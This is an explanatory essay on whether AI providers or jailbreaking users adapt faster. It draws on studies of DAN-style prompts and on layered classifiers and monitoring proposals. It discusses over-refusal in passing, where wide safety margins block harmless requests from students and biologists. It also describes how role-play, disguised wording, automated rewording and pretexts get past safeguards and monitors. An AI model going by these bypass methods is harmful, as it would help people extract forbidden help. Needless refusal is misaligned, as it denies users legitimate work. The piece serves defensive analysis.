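# Whether AI providers or users adapt faster to prompt-based misuse of language models

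## What a jailbreak is and what adapting faster means

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, forbid some uses of them, such as getting help with writing malware or with biological weapons. They train the models to refuse such requests and add further checks around the models. Prompt-based misuse is the attempt to get this forbidden help using only typed text. Soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, users shared prompts on social media that got past its refusals. Providers (the companies that train a model or serve it to users, and can change its safeguards) have been blocking such prompts ever since, and users have been looking for new ones. People who argue over which side adapts faster do not always mean the same thing by "jailbreak", "fix" or "faster".

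### Jailbreaks and their neighbours

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic, which makes Claude, similarly described jailbreaks in 2026 as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a more formal definition, in which an attacker takes a request P that the model was trained to refuse and submits a modified prompt P′, hoping for an on-topic answer to P. The attacker has access only to the chat window, not to the model's parameters or training data.

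Under this definition, an attempt counts as a jailbreak attack even if it fails. *Explained*, Kumari's November 2026 article in Business Standard, reports that Microsoft's definition requires the safeguards to fail. The stricter definition is better for comparing speed, because measuring time requires an event to start or stop the clock. Even then, a jailbreak counted as successful may have produced bad advice. Wei and colleagues, for example, counted any on-topic answer as a success and did not grade its accuracy.

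Some jailbreaks work for only a single request. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, which makes it far more useful to someone with a long project and many questions. Definitions vary, however. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reserves the term for a jailbreak that consistently extracts highly detailed answers to every target question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In July 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others were still drafting a standard definition. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a model has a universal jailbreak and both be right by their own definitions.

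Prompt injection is a different attack from jailbreaking. A third party hides instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page or an email. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this indirect prompt injection in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and note that its victim is often the user. They also use "direct" prompt injection for attacks by the user, which makes the term easy to confuse with jailbreaking. Simon Willison complained in a January 2024 blog note, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, that an earlier edition of the NIST document wrongly classed jailbreaking as prompt injection. Current testers tend to treat the two separately. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, has separate benchmarks for jailbreaks that seek help with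 chemical and biological weapons, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes another of its tests, for instructions that attackers hide in content.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Someone who can fine-tune a model can train it to stop refusing, which changes the model itself rather than only the prompt, as a jailbreak does. The difference matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the provider can no longer fix the copies in use.

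Someone using a stolen account may not need to trick the model if the account's real owner had permission to do what the thief wants. The defence is to check the user's identity. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an industry report on safeguards, classifies user verification as access control. Stolen accounts should matter more as providers reserve risky abilities for vetted customers. Anthropic expects to block penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts) and similar work in its model Claude Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

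### What a request passes through

When someone sends a request to a hosted model, meaning one that runs on the provider's servers, the provider's access controls have already determined which abilities the account can use. An input classifier, which is a separate model, first checks the prompt and blocks it if it classifies it as harmful. If the prompt gets through, the main model may still decline it, which is called trained refusal. If the model answers, an output classifier checks the answer and can stop it before the user receives all of it. In a slower check, the provider later searches its logs for accounts whose requests form a worrying pattern, and can restrict or ban them.

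Real systems do not follow this order strictly. In the design Anthropic settled on for its newer classifiers, a probe that needs very little compute screens all traffic using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a stronger classifier, which examines both the prompt and the answer. Kumari describes a related design at OpenAI that monitors internal signals during generation and can interrupt a response or block the model's use of a tool.

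Stacking layers helps to the extent that they fail on different prompts. If each of three layers let through one harmful attempt in ten, and their failures were independent, only one attempt in a thousand would pass all three. The real figure is probably higher. Vassilev and colleagues warn that detection systems can also be attacked, and that their failures may be correlated with those of the model they monitor. A disguised prompt that gets past the main model may also get past a classifier built from a similar model.

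When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it acknowledged that classifiers miss dangerous content and that users can sometimes jailbreak the classifiers themselves. In response, it blocked a range of requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and made that margin much wider than in any earlier launch. This causes false refusals, in which a safeguard blocks harmless requests. Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks* gives the example of students who ask about nuclear physics and get no answer. False refusals can still be rare across all traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that its best system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial run alongside the live service, compared with 0.38% for a 2025 predecessor. But the rate can be much higher among some groups of users, such as biologists.

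A provider could defeat nearly every jailbreak immediately by refusing nearly every request. A claim that providers are adapting faster is therefore meaningful only if their models refuse harmless requests about as often as before.

Most of these layers do not come with an open-weight model. The input and output classifiers and the account review are part of the hosted service, so whoever runs a downloaded copy decides whether to replace them. Trained refusal is stored in the model's parameters and is included in the download, but fine-tuning can remove it.

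### Why trained refusal can fail

Wei and colleagues traced jailbreaks to how companies train language models. A model first learns to predict text by training on a large and varied collection of it. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, and safety training teaches it to refuse some of them.

They called the first cause competing objectives. The model's training rewards it for continuing text plausibly, doing what the user asks and refusing harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. If refusing would mean disobeying an innocent-looking instruction or breaking an established pattern, the model sometimes complies with the harmful request. Role-play and claims of an educational purpose fall into this broad category.

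Their second cause, mismatched generalization, arises because safety training uses far less data, and less varied data, than the training that gave the model its abilities. The model can therefore process some inputs that look like nothing in its safety training, such as requests in disguised or unusual wording, and it answers them as it would answer anything else.

To test the idea, the three authors designed new attacks based on each cause and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests drawn from red-teaming by OpenAI and Anthropic, and 317 more that they had not looked at while designing the attacks. Red-teaming is an authorised attempt to break a model's safeguards to find weaknesses. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an answer, exceeded 96% overall for attacks based on the two causes. It was 100% on the 32 red-teaming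 requests, which earlier safety work had specifically addressed. When the authors altered the part of a prompt that was meant to make the attack succeed, the attack lost most of its effect.

Those rates were measured on 2023 models and don't show how a 2026 system would do. The explanation is still in use. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses both causes, and hypothesises that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination, because the combination lies outside what its safety training covered. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) is more cautious. It calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says that researchers still do not understand well why safeguards fail under particular attacks. That caution seems fair, because an explanation that helps people build attacks has some evidence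 behind it but could still be an incomplete account of what goes wrong inside the model.

If this account is roughly right, it bears on how fast providers can adapt. Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve the problem, because the conflict between goals comes from what the training optimises, and each new ability is one more thing for safety training to cover. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. A classifier outside the model avoids much of the conflict between goals, since it judges the exchange and doesn't also have to help the user. But it still has to keep up with the main model's abilities. If the main model can understand a disguised request and the classifier can't, the request gets through.

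### The two sides and what they want

The user community is everyone who looks for and shares jailbreaks, and its members want different things. Hobbyists enjoy the puzzle or dislike the restrictions. Independent researchers want to publish or to get the weakness fixed. Bounty hunters want the rewards providers offer for reports. Criminals want the forbidden output and have good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret so that it lasts.

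Much of this community therefore helps providers fix jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues told OpenAI and Anthropic of their preliminary results and withheld the exact prompts for their strongest attacks. How much researchers report depends on the terms. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Anthropic runs a locked-down programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is open to anyone and requires no confidentiality agreement, but pays nothing. A researcher who dislikes the terms may publish elsewhere or say nothing, and if they say nothing, the provider may not start adapting at all.

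Providers mostly do not claim to be aiming for a model that nobody can break. Mrinank Sharma, who leads safeguards research at Anthropic, told MIT Technology Review, in remarks repeated by Communications of the ACM, that the question is how much effort a jailbreak takes: "If the amount of effort is high enough, that deters a lot of people." Providers weigh that deterrence against the customers they lose to false refusals. Aman Priyanshu, a researcher at Cisco, described the contest to the same magazine as a "rat race" in which attackers and defenders keep overtaking each other. He may well be right, but it matters a great deal to the public whether the lead changes every day or twice a year.

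### Kinds of fix

A fix is a change by the provider that stops a known jailbreak from working. The simplest fix is to block the prompt by adding its text or distinctive phrases to a filter. This takes little work and doesn't require changing the model, but a user may get past the filter by rewording the prompt.

Retraining a classifier takes longer but has a broader effect. When Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology classifier, it said it rewrote the rules on what the classifier should allow and block, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught harmful content. The revision was meant to reduce false refusals, but closing a gap that lets attacks through would take much the same work. A provider can respond more quickly by widening the safety margin, which immediately blocks more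 attacks but also more harmless requests.

Retraining the model is the deepest fix because it changes what the model will agree to do, but it is laborious. Priyanshu points to the effort of collecting and annotating training examples, and the provider must then check that the new version has not become worse at ordinary work. Some jailbreaks may have no quicker fix. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreak severity accounts for those that exploit a fundamental capability and would take a long time to patch.

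Unlike the other measures, banning an account stops a person and leaves the jailbreak working for everybody else who knows it, so a ban on its own is a safeguard and not a fix in the strict sense. It requires logs, someone or something to review them, and a judgement about intent. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that identity checks make bans more effective, presumably because a banned user can otherwise come back under a new name.

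### Three times and a simple model

Three measurements track how fast users and providers adapt. The time to first jailbreak runs from when people get access to a model until one of them finds a jailbreak. Testers count it in calendar time or expert working hours, which differ widely when a thousand people search at once. The time to fix runs from the first use of a jailbreak until the provider has blocked it. It includes the time the provider takes to notice, which is hard to measure when the first user kept the jailbreak secret. The time to next jailbreak runs from a fix until users have a working replacement.

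After the first jailbreak, the history of a model alternates. A jailbreak works for a while, the provider blocks it, a clean spell follows, and then users find another. Call the time to fix F and the time to next jailbreak N. One full round lasts F + N, and a working jailbreak exists for F of it, so the share of time in which the model is open is

F / (F + N).

If the times vary from round to round, the formula still gives the long-run share when F and N are averages. For example, if a provider needs 7 days for a fix and users need 1 day for a replacement, the share is 7/8, or 87.5%. If the provider needs 1 day and users need 30, the share is 1/31, or about 3%. The table shows cases in between. All of these figures are hypothetical.

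| Time to fix (F) | Time to next jailbreak (N) | Share of time with a working jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 day | 87.5% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 50% |
| 7 days | 30 days | about 19% |
| 1 day | 30 days | about 3% |

The share depends only on the ratio of the two times, so it doesn't change if both sides become twice as fast. Jailbreaks are rare only when N is much larger than F. N must be 19 times F for a share of 5%, and 99 times F for 1%.

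The formula assumes that only one jailbreak is open at a time, but users may hold several. If a user has a spare, N is zero and the share is 100%, however quickly the provider works. The formula also does not distinguish a jailbreak that one person keeps secret from one that thousands share, or a trivial jailbreak from a serious one. Finally, it leaves out the time to first jailbreak. If a provider replaces a language model after four months and the first jailbreak takes two months to find, half the model's life has passed before the formula applies.

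"Faster" can refer to levels or trends. In levels, providers are faster if F is below N, which means the model is open less than half the time. A trend is a rise or fall in F or N over the years. The level and the trend can favor different sides. Suppose that in one year a provider cuts F from 30 days to 10 while N falls from 3 days to 2. The provider has improved far more than users have, and the share of time the model is open has fallen from 91% to 83%, but users are still well ahead. Or suppose that F stays at 2 days while N falls from 60 days to 20. The share nearly triples, from about 3% to about 9%, so someone who watches only the trend would say that users are winning, even though the provider is still well ahead.

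## The case that users adapt faster

Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the chief executive of Gray Swan, said of the safeguards on AI systems, "Determined individuals can bypass them, sometimes without significant effort." His comment appeared in *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a May 2026 article in The Spokesman-Review that was first published in The New York Times. Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) go further in *PrompTrend*, concluding from a study of online forums that "community innovation outpaces corporate defenses".

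People who think users adapt faster argue that an attacker needs only one prompt that works, while a provider has to stop every attempt. Attempts take almost no effort, and thousands of people can make them at once. When one succeeds, others can copy the prompt in minutes. The provider responds more slowly because it has to check that a fix doesn't block harmless requests. Some people also keep the jailbreaks they find secret, so the provider doesn't know what to fix.

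In the simple model above, the first two premises are reasons to expect a short time to next jailbreak (N), and the last two are reasons to expect a long time to fix (F). Copying affects how many people can use a jailbreak before it is fixed.

### The "Do Anything Now" prompts

The best-known example is the "Do Anything Now" prompt, or DAN, which asked ChatGPT to play a character that ignores OpenAI's rules. A Reddit user posted the first version on 15 December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot. The Know Your Meme entry *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* lists the versions that followed. Another user posted version 2.0 the next day to fix problems with the first. Version 3.0 came on 9 January 2023, around the time OpenAI cracked down on such prompts, and version 5.0 on 4 February. Vice reported that users posted version 6.0 and a simplified version on 7 February, and that OpenAI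 then seemed to have added more filters. Its reporter wrote, "Each time OpenAI catches up, users create new versions of the DAN prompt."

Users seem to have taken a few days to find each new jailbreak, but the record is too imprecise to prove it. Users chose the version numbers, and some revisions corrected faults in the prompt rather than responding to a provider's fix. Nobody recorded when each version stopped working. When Vice's reporter tried the prompt, ChatGPT agreed to play the character but still refused to break its rules. Sources also disagree about who created the prompt, since Business Insider credits a different Reddit user, a college student in electrical engineering.

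Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) give a far more careful record of that period in *Do Anything Now*. They collected prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023 in 14 places: three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They identified 1,405 of the 15,140 prompts (about 9%) as jailbreaks, mostly from the tags users had given them. Three people then labelled a sample of 400 prompts by hand and agreed almost perfectly with one another.

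The 131 "jailbreak communities" in the paper are groups of similar texts, not groups of people. An algorithm grouped prompts that took few edits to turn into one another. About 91% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts. One of the larger groups contained the original DAN prompt and its close variants. That group first appeared in the data on 8 January 2023 and stopped spreading after October, which the paper suggests may be because OpenAI kept patching.

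Users seemed to react to OpenAI's updates. Jailbreak prompts were longest in June, September and November 2023, the months when OpenAI introduced new versions with stronger security. But the correlation between prompt length and success was weak and could easily have been due to chance.

To test the prompts, Shen and colleagues took five from each of the 11 largest groups and combined them with 390 questions on topics that OpenAI's policy restricted. They asked each of six models every question five times. On the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the jailbreaks had an average attack success rate of 68.5%, and five of them exceeded 95% on both models. These averages are an imperfect measure of the jailbreaks' effect, because the questions included requests for legal opinions and political campaign material, which the models often answered without any jailbreak. The effect was much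 clearer for questions about illegal activity. GPT-3.5 answered 5% of those when asked directly, 52% with an average jailbreak and all of them with the best one.

The earliest of the five most effective prompts had been online for over 240 days. That is how long people could find the text, and it doesn't tell us how long the prompt worked, since the 95% figure comes from model versions fixed in March 2023. The authors also tested the jailbreaks on two later versions of GPT-3.5, with these results:

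| Version of GPT-3.5 | Success with no jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

By June, some of these groups had been circulating for four or five months, and the model was still about as vulnerable as in March. By November, 71% of the tested jailbreaks succeeded less than a tenth of the time. Rewording the prompts with software then raised the average success rate on the November version from 10.3% to as much as 38.8%, and the best jailbreak's rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. On average, it took fewer than ten rewordings to do better than the original text.

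This is probably the best measured support for the users' side. OpenAI took months to block a class of prompts, and a short automated search recovered part of their lost effectiveness, though the average jailbreak still did much worse than it had in June. The tests used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's programming interface, so they would have missed any extra filters on the ChatGPT website. The results also cover only one provider in 2023, before the newer classifiers described above.

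### One success against every attempt

The first premise is partly arithmetic. If each attempt has a chance p of success, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 50 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success, and 150 attempts give 95%. If the provider cuts the chance per attempt to 0.2%, users need about 1,500 attempts to reach the same 95%. That is a large improvement for the provider, but a crowd could still make 1,500 attempts in an afternoon.

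A single attempt may well have roughly these odds of success. Gasmi and colleagues built software that searched Reddit, Discord, GitHub (a site for sharing code) and other forums for weaknesses in language models. Between January and May 2025 it collected 198 distinct prompts, 42.9% of them from Discord and 31.3% from Reddit. The researchers altered each prompt in 71 ways, such as rewording or translating it, and tried the results on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. About 2% of the attempts produced harmful content. The rate was 2.8% for prompts from Discord, 2.1% for Reddit, 1.7% for security forums and 1.3% for GitHub. It ranged from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

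These rates are hard to interpret. They cover the altered prompts, so they do not measure how often the prompts worked as users posted them. Another 45% of the responses were ambiguous or partly compliant and were not counted as successes. A smaller set of tests in the paper gives success rates of 11% for low-risk prompts and 17% for moderate-risk ones, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 2%.

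More importantly for the question of speed, the study did not follow the prompts over time. The paper says that new variants often appear "within days of patches", which would be a very short time to next jailbreak. However, the study did not measure this, and the paper's source for it is a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. The study's software was designed to retest prompts after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, which could have shown how long each prompt kept working, but the paper leaves those retests for future work. The software found 42.9% of the prompts on Discord, but a single snapshot cannot establish that Discord users invented them.

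The premise is also flawed because the formula counts any success, even a jailbreak that works for only one request and is of little use for a long project. The attempts are not independent either. If a hundred people try variants of an idea the provider has already blocked, most of their attempts add little to the chance of success.

Repeated attempts are also risky for the attacker. In *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023), OpenAI says it may warn, suspend or ban users who keep sending prompts that break its rules. If a provider has a 2% chance of noticing each attempt, the same formula gives it a 95% chance of noticing an attacker who makes 150. So the provider, like the attacker, sometimes needs to succeed only once. How much this helps the provider depends on how easily attackers can open new accounts and whether they spread their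 attempts over many people.

Layers of safeguards complicate the premise further. Paruul Maheshwary, an Anthropic spokesperson, told the New York Times reporters, "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others," but as noted above, the layers may fail together. The arithmetic makes a good case that somebody will eventually get through. How soon depends on p and on how many different attempts people make in a day, and nobody outside the providers knows either number well.

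### Cheap attempts and a large crowd

There is strong evidence that attempting an attack takes little technical skill. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in December 2022 and January 2023. They note that earlier attacks on machine-learning systems took a lot of technical skill, whereas anyone who can write can attack a chatbot. They also describe an experiment by Yu and colleagues with 92 participants, in which people without computing training or expertise in language models jailbroke the models.

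Attempts also take little money. In 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 to get harmful answers out of six models, according to The Spokesman-Review. Their misinformation prompts worked every time on chatbots from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and more than 80% of the time on models from Google and OpenAI. Gasmi and colleagues found a rate of only 2% in the same year, probably because the testers asked for different things and counted success differently. The gap is a good reason not to treat any of these rates as the general odds of a jailbreak.

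Shen and colleagues counted about 13,500 members in r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a Reddit forum for sharing jailbreaks, in 2023. When Reddit banned the forum in December 2025, it had over 229,000 members, about 17 times as many (PiunikaWeb, 2025).

But most members of such a forum don't find jailbreaks. In the data from Shen and colleagues, only 183 accounts had posted one there. Across all 14 sources, 803 accounts had shared jailbreaks, and 79% of them had done so only once. Just 28 accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most active, a Discord user, posted 36 over about eight months and quickly moved from attacking GPT-3.5 to attacking GPT-4 and Google's Bard. A few people like that may be enough to keep new jailbreaks coming, but then the speed of the user community depends on them, and the number of members is very weak evidence of it.

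Many of the others are playing around. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed were driven mainly by curiosity and fun, with some concern about the harm the models could do. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey that included 168 men and 60 women who had tried jailbreaking a chatbot, found three common motives: exploring limits, entertainment and getting information that the chatbot had refused to give. Getting refused information was the least common of the three among men. Someone who wants to see a chatbot swear may stop when it does, and we can learn little from their success about how hard it is to get help with a weapon.

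Criminals have stronger motives, but they don't seem to be driving rapid adaptation in public. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examined 97,895 AI-related threads on cybercrime forums from November 2022 to December 2025. Sellers kept advertising models customised for crime until late 2024, and many forum users asked for free access to them, but there was very little discussion of whether these tools were useful. The number of threads discussing WormGPT, one of the best-known jailbroken models, never exceeded 25 at any time. Hughes and colleagues see "encouraging evidence" that providers' safeguards are helping to keep new harms from growing. Forums are imperfect evidence, since a criminal with a good jailbreak has no reason to discuss it there. Still, the claim that thousands of capable criminals are searching for jailbreaks at once needs other evidence,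 which people who argue that users adapt faster rarely supply.

The community also depends on platforms that other companies own. PiunikaWeb reported that, at about the time Reddit closed the forum, X was changing its rules to make jailbreaking punishable. Users can move elsewhere, and no source here measured whether the closure slowed them.

### Copying a success

A jailbreak is text, so it is easy to copy. In early 2023 Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, set up a website called Jailbreak Chat, where visitors could submit jailbreaks, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. Albert told Metz that his newsletter on jailbreaks already had several thousand followers. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) notes that users could change their votes at any time, so the running total gave some indication of a prompt's success as the months passed.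 The site showed the most popular prompts near the top, and newcomers could start with those.

Copying a jailbreak prompt takes seconds, but in 2023 prompts took much longer to spread through the community. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. Most did not spread far. Groups of fewer than nine prompts typically involved two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger groups involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. The researchers suspect that people share the jailbreaks that work and drop the rest, which would make the community a fairly good but slow filter.

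Public sharing also helps the provider. OpenAI could read Jailbreak Chat as easily as anyone else, and its president, Greg Brockman, reposted one of Albert's posts, writing, "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models." A user whom Business Insider interviewed said that their queries were helping OpenAI build its guardrails. Inie and colleagues also say that the collections kept by a few very active users became a resource for model developers. A jailbreak that spreads in minutes can therefore reach the people who will block it just as quickly, and the outcome then depends on how long the provider takes to act.

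A copied prompt may also fail on other models. In 2023, the best prompts that Shen and colleagues tested worked over 90% of the time on each of the six models, even though people had mostly written them for ChatGPT. Two years later, Gasmi and colleagues found that only 17% of their 71 alterations had a success rate above 2% in more than one model family. The studies measured different things, so comparing them doesn't prove that jailbreaks have become less portable. If they have, each success is less useful to the community than it used to be, because users have to repeat more of the work for every provider.

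### Checking a fix against harmless use

Providers sometimes leave a jailbreak open because closing it would hurt legitimate customers. In April 2026, researchers at the security company LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network if they claimed to be testing the network's defences. Blocking such requests could stop criminals but also prevent companies from testing their own networks. LayerX told Anthropic, and the jailbreak was still open weeks later, when the New York Times article appeared. LayerX's chief executive, Or Eshed, expects a large number of attacks to force AI companies to rethink this approach.

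The example only partly supports the premise. Anthropic may have had a workable fix and decided that its drawbacks were too great, in which case testing wasn't what held it back. F is still long in the model, because users can keep using the jailbreak, but this doesn't show that Anthropic was unable to respond quickly.

Some fixes seem to affect harmless users very little. Shen and colleagues put harmless questions, such as a simple sum, into old jailbreak prompts and found that the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused those too. It answered forbidden questions asked without a jailbreak about as often as the March version had. They inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the jailbreak prompts themselves. Very few people would use a known jailbreak to ask a harmless question, so a provider could probably release such a block without much testing.

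Blocking a whole family of jailbreaks is harder than blocking a single prompt. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and stories, because both ask the model to play a character. If a provider blocks everything similar to a known jailbreak, it will annoy people who are writing fiction. Checking for false refusals could therefore plausibly slow broad fixes, but a provider can also block too much at first and narrow the block later. No study discussed here measured how much of the time to fix is spent on this checking.

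### Jailbreaks that finders keep secret

There is some direct evidence that users hoard jailbreaks. New York Times reporters say that some people keep a new jailbreak to themselves so they can use it before AI companies block it. Shen and colleagues found Discord users explicitly asking others not to post certain prompts on public platforms. One group of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites and 142 days to Reddit, far longer than the average lag of 23 days.

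How much remains hidden is much less certain. Gasmi and colleagues scored the risk of each prompt in their collection from 0 to 100, and none scored above 47. They suggest that the most dangerous jailbreaks probably stay in private research or criminal forums. That may be right, but we would also expect to find no severe jailbreaks in public if they were rare everywhere.

If hoarding is common, it is a serious problem for providers, because it lengthens F and cuts N to zero for anyone with a spare jailbreak. But a secret jailbreak still has to pass through the provider's servers when somebody uses it, so the provider may catch the user without learning of the jailbreak from a public forum. According to the New York Times article, Anthropic found by monitoring activity on its systems that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude in attempts to break into roughly 30 companies and government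 agencies. Experts told the reporters that such monitoring has weaknesses, because providers have to watch a huge volume of activity and are wary of banning legitimate customers.

Hoarding is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, because users who could replace any jailbreak within a day or two would have little reason to hide one. People who ask each other to keep a prompt off Reddit presumably expect replacing it to take work. More hoarding therefore probably indicates a longer time to next jailbreak for the jailbreaks people value most, even if DAN-style prompts for making a chatbot swear are easy to replace.

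## The case that providers adapt faster

People who think providers adapt faster point out that users search for jailbreaks inside a system that the provider owns, records and can change at any time. One fix reaches every user at once. The provider can also ban people who keep trying, so failed attempts put their access at risk. Serious misuse usually takes many answers over days or weeks, so a jailbreak that lasts a few hours may be of little use.

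Providers can see the traffic and fix the system centrally, which should shorten the time to fix (F), and bans should lengthen the time to next jailbreak (N). If the point about many answers is right, a model can be open to jailbreaks for a noticeable share of the time and still be of little use to the people who could do the most harm with it. Supporters also cite classifiers that developers can retrain from a few examples, and the rising number of expert hours needed to break new models.

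An early statement of the case is Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a January 2024 post written mostly by Ryan Greenblatt. He supposed that future models might be as easy to jailbreak as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and asked how a company could still prevent a catastrophe.

### Seeing the traffic

For a model with advanced knowledge of biology, Greenblatt proposed that several different monitoring models check the traffic and that human experts read the most suspicious part, perhaps 1%. One monitor might check only the question, another only the answer, and another a paraphrase, so that a prompt that gets past one does not get past them all. The monitors would also flag attempts to jailbreak the model on any topic, so attackers would be detected through their failed attempts before they had a working jailbreak.

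He also suggested an automated system that reads jailbreak forums, tests the latest prompts and turns them into training data for the classifiers, subject to human approval. The company could then search its recent traffic for similar prompts. But attackers could post misleading examples to corrupt the training data.

But a provider can record a jailbreak without noticing it. If a prompt completely evades the monitors, nothing distinguishes it from the millions of ordinary conversations in the logs. The provider's view of its own traffic therefore helps most against clumsy attackers and people who are still experimenting.

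### One fix for every user

The provider of a hosted model can change its safeguards on its own servers, and the change applies to every user's next request. By contrast, when a company fixes a flaw in software that runs on customers' computers, each customer has to install the update, and attackers can keep using the flaw against those who don't.

Events in June 2026 showed how much control a provider has over its models. The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July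 with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer than others for it to come back. A provider that sells through other companies' platforms may not be able to make changes on all of them equally quickly.

Distribution is only the last part of F. If a provider takes three weeks to notice a jailbreak and another week to retrain a classifier, instant distribution doesn't shorten those four weeks. Instant distribution also means that a faulty block reaches every customer at once, which is a good reason to test it first.

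### What failed attempts cost

Repeated attempts also give the provider repeated chances to notice, as the previous section mentioned, and Greenblatt built his plan on this. Suppose that a would-be bioterrorist needs answers to 100 queries, and that the monitors pick out each one with a probability of only 5%. If the detections are independent, the chance of catching this person before the end is

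1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

The monitors can be this weak because a single detection leads to a permanent ban and a report to the FBI. Greenblatt assumed that staff would have to read only the most suspicious 0.1% of all queries.

The result depends heavily on each query having an independent chance of being caught. If half of all attackers have found a disguise that the monitors never detect, and the monitors catch the other half 10% of the time on each query, the average is still 5% per query, but the provider catches only about half of the attackers. Greenblatt accepted that his plan fails against someone who can consistently fool both the model and its monitors. He hoped that such a disguise would be very hard to develop, since users can't make many attempts before being banned.

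More attackers also make it more likely that one will escape notice. If 200 people try and each has a 0.6% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one gets through is about 70%. To address this, Greenblatt proposed a rule that if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build bioweapons with the company's models, the company must shut down the biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable.

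Greenblatt's plan would enforce bans by requiring people to submit identification such as a passport to use the biology model. Everyone else would get a model that never learned the dangerous material. He didn't think a company could separate hacking skills from an ordinary model in the same way. He also conceded that identity checks might be impossible on the main service, and that the company might then be unable to ban people effectively.

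### Why a short-lived jailbreak may be worth little

Greenblatt considered a small team without top expertise that repeatedly gets stuck while trying to make a biological weapon. He guessed that it would need at least hundreds of answers, and possibly thousands. He also wrote that keeping the total number of cybercrime queries under 100,000 might be enough to keep damage below $100 million. The provider can then tolerate quite a few successful jailbreaks.

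In the simple model, if F is 1 day and N is 10 days, a working jailbreak is available 1 day in 11. A project that requires the language model's help on 30 separate days would then take about 330 days for someone who relies on jailbreaks that others find. Many people would give up, and the provider would have most of a year to catch the rest.

But an attacker who can save up questions until a jailbreak works needs one to work on far fewer days. Greenblatt also mentioned a scenario in which between 1 and 30 very good answers would be dangerous. A jailbreak that lasts one afternoon is long enough to get that many. Greenblatt doubted that such use would help much with bioterrorism, but he wasn't sure, and he said that the disagreement might depend on that question.

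### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) turns this reasoning into a procedure. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical company whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The company has to show that, with safeguards, the assistant doesn't raise the expected harm above a set threshold. It considers misuse by novices who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

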